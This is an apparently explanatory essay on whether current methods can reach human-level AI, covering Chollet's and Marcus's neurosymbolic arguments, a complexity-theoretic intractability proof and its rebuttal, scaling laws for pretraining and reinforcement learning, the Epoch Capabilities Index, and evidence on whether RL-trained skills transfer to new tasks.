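François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, a system that learned a card game in ten games is far more intelligent than one that needed ten million to play equally well. Developers can also give a system skill by writing rules by hand.

Chollet therefore counts built-in knowledge against a system. He would give a chess program full of expert advice little credit for playing well. He would allow a machine roughly what human infants seem to have, such as a sense of objects, goals, number and simple geometry, and then test how far it gets. This overlaps with the list that Lake and his co-authors drew up, but it doesn't support building in everything an adult knows.

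Chollet has also argued that deep learning fits smooth curves through its training examples, which works between the examples but fails beyond them. A network of the units described earlier can only produce straight lines joined at corners, and past the last corner it continues in a straight line. Suppose such a network has learned to square numbers almost perfectly up to 10. The curve's slope there is 20, so for an input of 20 the network predicts about 100 + 20 × 10 = 300, but the right answer is 400. The short program "multiply the number by itself" is right for every number. Chollet has therefore favored systems in which a network guides a search for programs.

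The argument is sound for a network that must answer in one step, but less clearly so for a language model that can write out a long multiplication or call a calculator. This is because the written procedure is itself a program, and the network only has to carry out small, familiar steps. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, had expected even successful AI systems to need many more actions than people in its games, but reports that this guess was wrong.

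### Cao: a net with holes

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, applies a similar objection to invention. Cao told Transformer that a language model is "a very, very dense net" whose holes shrink with more data and parameters but never disappear. In Cao's view, people keep revising a graph of concepts, which is how our ancestors could arrive at ideas such as number and entropy. A model's weights are fixed after training, so Cao thinks it can only recombine what it has stored. Cao proposes connecting the model to a symbolic procedure.

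Fixed weights are less limiting than this suggests. A computer's processor has fixed circuits, yet it can run programs that nobody had thought of when it was made, because the programs are in memory. A model that writes notes and reads them back has this kind of memory, and could in principle define a new concept there and use it. That doesn't show that today's models are good at forming concepts, and notes may be a poor substitute for changing the weights. But "only recombines" is a weak criticism by itself, because every formal proof, including the famous ones, recombines known rules of inference.

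Cao's company says an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system proposed a layered lattice of scales like a butterfly's wing. The Transformer journalist and her editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists have published work on such lattices for decades. The example therefore gives little reason to think the system's symbolic part did anything a language model couldn't.

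### A proof that it cannot be done?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a far stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow disproportionately as situations become more complex. If the work doubled with each extra bit needed to describe a situation, 100 extra bits would multiply it by about 10³⁰.

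The proof gives an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, very generous conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She is looking for a program A, no longer than some limit, and she knows that a suitable one exists. For a situation s, write B for the set of all possible responses and B_s for those a person might give. Her program has to satisfy

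probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

where |B| means the number of responses in B, and ε is a small margin that may shrink as situations get longer, though not too fast. If 5 of 100 possible responses are human-like, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and she needs to do only slightly better. She doesn't even need to succeed on every attempt.

The argument then goes by contradiction:

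1. Consider a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each a string of bits and a single answer bit. Either some short program predicts the answer bit perfectly, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin flip. The task is to tell which.
2. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result from which it follows that this puzzle is intractable, on the standard assumption that problems known as NP-hard have no fast solution.
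3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. Give it the puzzle's pairs, with the strings as situations and the answer bits as behavior.
4. Test the program it returns on fresh pairs. Repeat this several times and keep the best program. If it beats a coin flip, a perfect program exists, and otherwise none does.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method cannot exist.

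One paper concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" whose resemblance to a human mind fails under proper testing.

The logic holds for a method that has to work on every possible D, but Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the engineer needs a method for just one D, the distribution of human behavior, which is highly structured. The puzzle's pairs can come from anywhere, so a method that learned human behavior well could fail on them completely, in which case the third step doesn't follow. Without that step, the argument shows only that no method learns everything, which computer scientists have known for decades.

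Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, shows the problem by replacing "human behavior" in the proof with "recognizing the objects in ImageNet photographs". The same steps would then prove that nobody can train a network to do this, but researchers did it in 2012. One reason they succeeded is that their network's structure suited natural images. A proof about AGI would have to show that no structure suits human behavior in the same way.

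One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can carry out algorithms by hand, so human behavior might include the outputs of nearly any algorithm, even hard ones. Guerzhoy answers that people do long calculations with pen and paper. If the written steps are in the data, learning gets easier, as it did with the 30 hidden switches. If the steps are missing, the task may be both impossible and pointless, like predicting a message encrypted with a secret random key. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof doesn't rule out learning AGI, not that he has shown it to be feasible.

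Computer scientists often make the related point that a problem can be hard in the worst case but much easier on average. A comment in the Hacker News thread *Complexity No Bar to AI* gives the example of the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through many cities, which is NP-hard. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route for an instance with 85,900 stops.

Evolution is another counterexample, though an inexact one. It produced human minds without astronomical resources, but it never had to match a specified set of behaviors, as the theorem requires. Children are a closer case, because they learn to talk and behave like the people around them from limited and messy examples, and do far better than chance. Defenders of the proof can correctly reply that children inherit a brain suited to the job, but they would then be conceding Guerzhoy's point that the right starting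 structure can make a hard learning problem easy.

Language models also seem to meet the standard already for one kind of human behavior, since they predict the next word a person wrote far more often than chance. The paper claims that such systems are wrong in exponentially many situations, but its formula weights situations by how often they come up, so a model can be wrong in a huge number of rare ones and still meet the standard. The result describes what happens as situations grow without limit, and no single measurement can refute it. It would also apply to neurosymbolic systems that learned from the same data, so it doesn't support adding symbols.

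### Symbols that nobody built in

Although the proof implies failure, Marcus was claiming success in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes turned into a compact code. One note was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing two colored mechanisms. Others recorded the level, the player's coordinates and the location of each control. When a different harness let Astra run programs, it wrote its own tools. In a maze game with guards, it started with a maze solver, added code for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

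In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that after campaigning for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, he found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds them. He called this judgment very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

The usual answer, an old one, is that networks of simple units have learned to do what was said to need symbols or built-in knowledge. In 2016 Lake and colleagues described a school of thought in which rules, grammars and programs emerge from simpler processes that contain no symbols. Geoffrey Hinton holds a strong version of this view. Neon Vagabond's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, a copy of a 2025 essay by Marcus, quotes Hinton as saying in 2020 that deep learning "is going to be able to do everything", and that GPT-3 was about a thousand times smaller than a brain.

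Astra's shorthand favors Hinton's side on the question of who has to supply the symbols. No programmer wrote the notation, and under the standard harness no outside program interpreted it, so the network had to both write and read it. Chollet described the shorthand as emergent, according to Latent Space's summary of his comments. But the network had learned the idea of notation from human text full of algebra and computer code, much as schoolchildren learn symbols that other people devised. Marcus can also fairly say that the successful system uses explicit symbols, which he had long said would be necessary. He never asked anyone to abandon deep learning, and in 2018 he described it as one tool among many.

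Marcus's record of predictions is mixed. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) said that the approach behind ChatGPT "will soon flame out", but two years later he called Astra a genuine advance. He also predicted in 2024 that methods relying on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and that forecast was more accurate.

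In mathematics, people did build much of the symbolic machinery. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge and Claude's proof relied on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines that contributors wrote over years. He presumes that mathlib is of little value for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics, and says that formal verification is difficult to achieve outside mathematics. This is a good reason to expect slower progress outside mathematics, but it hardly shows that the network itself lacks something, since Lean checks proofs but doesn't come up with them, and human mathematicians use it too.

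Protein folding supports Marcus's side less clearly. An interview in Communications of the ACM cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning program for predicting protein structures, as a neurosymbolic success. AlphaFold 2 had a good deal of geometry built into its design, but its 2024 successor dropped much of that, predicted the positions of atoms more directly, and was more accurate on many kinds of molecule.

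### What would decide it

Part of the disagreement is about definitions, and experiments could settle the rest. If "neurosymbolic" covers a language model that writes and runs Python, then most coding agents are neurosymbolic and Marcus is right by definition. Hinton is right by definition if "deep learning" covers any system whose abilities come from training.

Researchers could test whether Astra's notes affect its plans by changing a single entry, for instance a recorded length from 1 to 3, and checking whether the next plan changes as the new value requires. Li and colleagues did the same with the Othello network when they flipped a disc in its internal board. If the plans did not change, that would suggest the notes play little part in the planning.

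Robustness needs a different test. A system that has the rule for the Tower of Hanoi should handle more disks, renamed pegs and unfamiliar colors, and its errors should rise no faster than the number of moves explains. If performance collapsed after a harmless change of labels, Marcus would be right that the system never had the rule. Another useful experiment would be to train a large model on text with the code and algebra removed. If the model still developed a shorthand, that would be strong evidence that networks can develop symbols for themselves. If it did not, we would know that the code and algebra people invented were essential.

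In December 2024 Marcus also made a public bet, for which he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks for AI to accomplish by the end of 2027. The user gleem reproduces the list in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in its world. In early September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of the ten. The video game task closely resembles the *Frostbite* complaint, but it is a better test because it covers games that nobody has chosen in advance. If an agent passed with a general-purpose harness, little would remain of the argument that people must build the knowledge in, but if it passed only after engineers had written a planner for each type of game, the result would support Marcus.

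## Whether more computation keeps buying better performance

How much knowledge people have to build into a network depends partly on how much networks improve with more computation alone. Researchers study this with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to small training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. For current methods to reach human-level ability, performance has to keep rising with computation, and each further gain has to stay affordable.

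### Pretraining

Pretraining scores a model by its loss, the average surprise per token. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power law,

loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the computation spent on training, and a and b are constants that come from the fit. Similar formulas held for network size and amount of data, over several orders of magnitude.

The exponent b determines how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at about 0.05 for computation. At that value, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

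That sounds hopeless, but nobody could halve the whole loss anyway, because some text is unpredictable. No model can know what name a novelist will give the next character. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor,

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A network with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens gets a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 lies above the floor. Making both the network and the data ten times larger takes a hundred times the computation and cuts that 0.25 to 0.12. So a hundredfold increase halves the part of the loss that training can remove, while the loss as a whole drops by only 6%. The formula doesn't tell us how much that 6% is worth.

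The two groups disagreed about how to use additional computation. For ten times the computation, the 2020 law called for a network about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much text. The 2022 study recommended making both about 3.2 times larger. The 2020 result was skewed because Kaplan and colleagues had tested smaller networks and had not counted some of their parameters.

This mistake wasted computation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. By the 2022 rule, OpenAI should have used the same computation to train a model with roughly 50 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticize both groups for not checking their fitted laws at a larger scale, and credit DeepSeek with doing so in 2024. The criticism is a little harsh on the 2022 group,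 which followed its own advice in training the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Chinchilla outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about as much computation.

### Why a smooth loss can hide a sudden ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and an ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose a certain kind of reasoning matters for one token in 10,000, and the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from 1% to 100%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.6 nats, but the average falls by less than 0.0005, which is too small to notice on a chart. Gwern Branwen similarly points out that reasoning only rarely helps to predict the next token.

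Steady improvement can also look sudden on a task with many steps. If a calculation has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it finishes correctly about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% accuracy per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A scaling law for the loss may forecast per-step accuracy quite well without predicting when the model will complete the whole task often enough to be useful. A company can therefore predict a training run's loss and still not know what the finished model will be able to do.

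### Does reinforcement learning have scaling laws?

The pretraining scaling laws describe a network that learns from a fixed body of text. An RL agent's data change as its policy changes, and its designer chooses the reward, so researchers could not assume that similar laws would hold.

In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with an actor-critic agent, whose network both chooses actions and estimates a value function. They trained it separately on two games that generate new levels. In Starpilot the agent flies a spaceship and shoots enemies. In Craftax it gathers resources, makes tools and fights its way down through a dungeon.

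They first searched for the best training settings at budgets of up to 10¹⁶ operations, then predicted the best settings for 10¹⁷. In Craftax the predicted settings scored 63.5, while the best settings found by a full search scored 64.8. They also trained networks of many sizes on budgets up to 10¹⁷ and predicted the best size for a budget ten times as large. The prediction was 3% too large in Craftax and 31% too large in Starpilot, though the oversized network played nearly as well as the best one. In both games, when the budget grew tenfold, the best network did about 2.7 times as much computation per frame and trained on about 3.7 times as many frames. That is close to the equal split the 2022 study recommended for text.

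Performance was harder to forecast, because game scores don't rise steadily as an agent learns. The researchers therefore used Elo, the chess rating system. Both games have only one player, so they ran every trained agent on the same 1,024 reserved levels and, for each pair of agents, counted a win for the one that scored higher on a level. With each tenfold increase in computation, the resulting ratings rose by a nearly constant amount, about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

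On the usual Elo scale, a player with a lead of d points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of matches. A lead of 241 gives 80% and a lead of 224 gives 78%. So an agent with ten times the computation gets the higher score on about four levels out of five, and under the law the next tenfold increase should give the same advantage again.

For a final test, the researchers trained one agent per game with 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred times the largest budget they had used to fit the laws. The Craftax agent reached 54.0% on the benchmark, more than double the previous published record of 20.6%. It trained on 135 billion frames, compared with the earlier agent's 4 billion, so the record shows what more computation can achieve, not that the agent learns quickly.

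In both games the agent's rating was about 80 points below the forecast. The shortfall matters more in Craftax, where agents of the predicted size gained only 123 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations, which corresponds to winning 67% of matches rather than 78%. This could be the start of a plateau, or the predicted size could have been wrong, since nobody tried other sizes at that scale. The largest run used about 1/30,000 of the computation used to train GPT-3, so the laws are still far from covering anything like a frontier system.

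The study also found that the trend reversed for a stretch in Craftax, where a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. The researchers conjecture that the agent first learned to fight the enemies on the opening level, an easy source of reward, then learned to find the door to the dungeon, which gave more reward, and stopped fighting. Because the agent was replacing one skill with another, it would have had little use for extra capacity, while the smaller network could play more frames with the same amount of computation. Records of what the agents achieved fit this account.

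A model in pretraining can't drop a subject in this way, because its output doesn't affect which text it is trained on. Zheng and colleagues conclude that how well RL scales depends on how an environment's rewards line up, and that a single law may not apply to every environment. They tested one algorithm on two games, which is enough to provide a counterexample but not to show how common such cases are. Related environments may still share a law. In 2021 Andy Jones found that the law for the board game Hex changed predictably with board size, so experiments on small boards could forecast results on larger ones. No one has shown a similar relationship between Hex and, say, legal work.

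Skills might also compete inside one network. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training a single model on many tasks produces a compromise. If one task needs a certain weight to be 0 and another needs it to be 10, training on both may leave it at 5, which suits neither. They prefer systems that send each task to a specialist. But a large enough network can identify the task from the input and use different weights for each, so it need not compromise. Their comparison also assumes that the system almost always picks the right specialist, and doing so is much of the difficulty.

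### Reinforcement learning in language models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on the first large study of how language models respond to more RL. Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, a commentary in an AI newsletter, called it the first definitive paper on the subject. It describes each training run with an S-shaped curve,

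score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (H / C)^s)

where C is the computation spent so far, H is the amount at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Take a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and let s be 1. It reaches 40% when C equals H, 56% at ten times that, and 59.6% at a hundred times. The last tenfold increase buys almost nothing.

Under a power law, more computation always improves performance, but this curve levels off at a ceiling. Some design choices, such as the exact formula that training maximizes, moved the ceiling, while many others changed only how quickly a run approached it. The strongest version of the claim, that more computation is enough, therefore looks wrong for RL with a fixed recipe. Scaling combined with refinements to the recipe still looks plausible, because each better recipe lets additional computation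 improve performance further.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (November 2025), estimates how much RL computation it takes to replace other kinds. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, on AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam. Using 100 times more computation to answer the questions raised the model's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL training therefore added about half as many points, so going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the training. A later OpenAI chart is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% across the o1 and o3 models with 10,000 times more RL training.

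He then compared this with pretraining. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each used about a hundred times more pretraining computation. Earlier estimates, one of them from Jones's work on Hex, suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more computation per answer to match the gain from one such step. Doubling the number of factors of ten, from three to six, means that RL would need about a million times more computation.

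RL was nevertheless cheap at first because companies had done so little of it. If o1's RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining, then o3's, with ten times as much, added only 10%. RL stopped being cheap once it cost as much as pretraining, which seems to have happened with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. From there, ten times more RL makes the total training cost 5.5 times larger, and every further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains from RL ran out. After that, companies would mostly have to improve performance by using more computation on each answer, which raises the cost of every use.

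The direction of Ord's estimate is more reliable than its size. It rests on one company's charts for one exam. Because other companies keep their curves secret, he had to assume that their methods scale no better. His figure of a million is also very sensitive to the exponents, and would fall to about 30,000 if RL needed one and a half times as many factors of ten as thinking longer does, instead of twice as many.

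Some people replied that companies have no reason to make an inefficient method a million times bigger when they can look for a better one. Past progress supports this reply. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that better training algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three to six each year. At those rates, better algorithms alone would make up a factor of a million in roughly 8 to 13 years. But these estimates mostly describe pretraining and older image models, so Ord's critics would have to show that RL will improve as quickly.

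### Text, environments, money and power

If data must grow in step with network size, a hundred times the computation requires ten times the text. A run a hundred times larger than the one for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would need about 450 trillion tokens. In 2025 *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, a set of notes on a post by the researcher Jack Morris, described pretraining as close to the upper bound of what the web holds. Training on the same text several times helps somewhat. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes work almost as well as fresh text. By the same rule, four passes let a given supply of text support 16 times as much computation.

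Genewein and colleagues think models may get past the shortage of text "relatively smoothly" by learning from data they generate through their own actions. This has worked in mathematics, but in other fields environments become the limit, because someone has to build the tasks and the means of grading them. Grading also takes computation. According to the notes on Morris's post, a coding agent's environment has to compile each program and run its tests, so ordinary processors can become the bottleneck while the expensive chips sit idle.

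Money is the limit most likely to matter soon. Sutton's bitter lesson depends on computation getting steadily cheaper, and for six decades the amount a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year. But the computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about four a year, mostly because companies increased their spending on hardware by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If spending keeps growing at that rate for five years, a company that now pays $1 billion for a training run will be paying almost $100 billion.

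Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation grows about tenfold a year, the product of yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). Recent figures suggest somewhat slower growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Because the 2.5 already includes gains from better chips, multiplying it by the threefold gain from algorithms gives about 7.5 times a year. Over three years, the gap between the two estimates compounds to more than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about algorithms.

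Revenue eventually has to pay for most of this spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Growth like that could support more spending for a while. It has since become less even, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had hardly changed in the two months to the end of November.

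Falling prices weaken Ord's worry about models that think for longer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year even if investment stops growing. At that rate, after about two and a half years, a model that needs 30 times more computation per answer than its predecessor would cost as much per answer as the predecessor originally did.

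Electricity matters mainly for the extreme cases. Ord calculated that a million times Grok 4's training computation would need five new data centers for every chip in the original one, along with five years of the whole world's electricity, which rules out an increase of that size. By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold increase would be very expensive but physically possible. It would use about four and a half hours of the world's electricity, plus some 20 million chips if the run took no longer than before.

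### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best models have kept improving, which suggests that returns to computation have not collapsed. Single tests are a poor measure of this improvement because models soon reach the top scores. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method comes from educational testing, where students who took different exams still have to be compared. It estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, so that

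expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

where s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model exactly as capable as a benchmark is difficult should score 50%. With s at 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it 88%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third that shared a test with each of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and the published index rescales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

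| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it appeared, was built mainly by scaling up pretraining. It scored only slightly higher than o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months earlier.

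The trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, predicted a best score of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to AI research might be speeding up progress, but that Fable's score is a single data point.

These numbers fit poorly with Ord's forecast. The index rose about as much in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 as it had in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But Ord had allowed for a jump or two. The index also doesn't record how much computation each answer took, so part of the gain may have come from models thinking longer, as he expected. There is little sign of the slowdown that Sutskever's "age of research" might suggest, though new research ideas could be part of the reason.

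The index also can't show how much of the rise came from computation, because it tracks progress against time rather than computation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier RL, longer written reasoning and more computation per answer arrived within a few months of each other. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. These three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual problem, without tools, and showed no acceleration. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Still, the results fit what one would expect if RL mostly improved models at the kind of work developers train them on.

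A point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the statistical model, so the step from 150 to 170 need not be as large as the step from 130 to 150. The index also has no mark for human level, and adding one would be difficult because some tasks that nearly everyone finds easy are hard for models, and vice versa. It is also unclear whether any single number can show generality, since a model could gain several points by improving only at mathematics.

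## Whether skills trained by reward carry over to other tasks

A model that improves only at mathematics can still score higher on a broad index, so it matters whether skill at mathematics carries over to other tasks. If RL improves only the skills that developers reward, they will have to train a model on each task separately. That model would also fall short of human-level ability across domains, which includes tasks it was not trained for.

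Even if skills don't carry over between tasks, AI companies might be able to train a system on each task separately. The US government's O*NET database describes about 900 occupations and roughly 19,000 tasks. If a training environment for each task cost $100,000 (an assumption, and probably a low one for surgery), the whole list would cost $1.9 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. But the list would go out of date as jobs changed, and the system would be stuck on any task that wasn't on it.

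The four views differ on whether skills trained by reward carry over to other tasks. The view that scale plus refinements are enough requires either that these skills carry over or that training environments become very cheap. Sutskever's comparison of two students implies that skills carry over poorly. Silver could accept that no skills carry over, provided an agent learns each new one quickly.

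Skills can transfer to new instances of the same task, to new tasks in the same domain, or to new domains. For example, a model that has practiced some algebra problems might solve new algebra problems, get better at geometry, or get better at booking travel. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the evidence for generalization in RL concerns cases close to the training tasks, such as an agent that learns to shop on Amazon and then shops on eBay.

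### New levels and new games

Early deep RL agents often failed even on new instances of the tasks they were trained on. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured this with CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels at random. They trained agents on 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on the training levels, and a gap remained at 16,000. In a follow-up with 16 games, some agents needed about 10,000 levels to close the gap.

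Song, Jiang and colleagues, in *Generalization Mysteries in Reinforcement Learning*, show one way skills can fail to carry over. In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a map of what influenced an agent's choices highlighted the background. The background scrolls as Sonic runs, so an agent can use it to track its progress through a level it has memorized, but this doesn't help on a new level. In Microsoft Research's *Panel* (2021), researchers were still discussing why agents struggled to carry what they had learned into new environments.

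That year DeepMind varied the games as well as the levels. For its XLand project, it built three-dimensional worlds and gave agents goals made from simple parts, such as being near a purple cube while keeping an opponent away from it. Each agent in the final generation took 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The agents earned some reward on every computer-generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. They could also play hand-written games they had not trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. They learned some harder new tasks with 30 minutes of extra training, while agents trained from scratch could not learn them.

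The XLand results are good evidence that skills trained by reward transfer to new tasks within a domain. They provide no evidence about transfer to a domain that looks and works differently, because all the tasks shared the same physics and the same few movements.

Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model with 1.2 billion parameters, learned 604 varied tasks by imitation and reached at least half of the expert score on 450 of them. In a test with a robot arm, it succeeded in about half its attempts to stack blocks of shapes it had not practiced with, roughly the same rate as a model trained only for stacking. So one network could learn many skills, but training on hundreds of other tasks hardly helped with stacking in this test.

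### Does reward add abilities or only reliability?

In language models, the argument begins with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3, without first showing it example answers. DeepSeek used a template to prompt the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and a program to reward correct answers and the correct format.

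*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning (RL) raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Nature Asia gives 77.9% for the version published in *Nature* in September 2025. The model could already solve about one problem in six before RL, so we can't tell from these scores whether RL taught it new mathematics or made it more reliable at mathematics it already knew.

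Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance on each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128 is about 92%. Now suppose RL raises the chance on one problem to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@128 falls to 50%. The model has become much more useful, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

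Yue and colleagues found that across mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, models did better after RL when they had one attempt at a problem, but the pretrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at one set of science and mathematics problems, the largest pretrained model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the pretrained model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had answered correctly, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them.

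Several later papers reported that RL can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, which Yue and colleagues had not observed. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a notation for the programs that solve the puzzles, so no model could have read any solutions in pretraining. A small model solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RL also failed, because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and after about 100 steps went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

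The same recipe never got off zero on a harder family of puzzles, so partial credit helps only when it leads somewhere.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a stronger model to supply the missing successes. In each of three rounds, they picked about 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions, and then ran RL. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The method is useful, but it is weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, because some of the gain came from the stronger model's solutions, and they had already found that learning from a stronger model adds abilities.

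Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) could reconcile these results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* because they controlled all of the model's training data. They pretrained a small network on invented word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL on problems in that range raised pass@1 but not pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly harder than anything in pretraining, also raised pass@128 on harder problems. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked less well because the problems were too hard.

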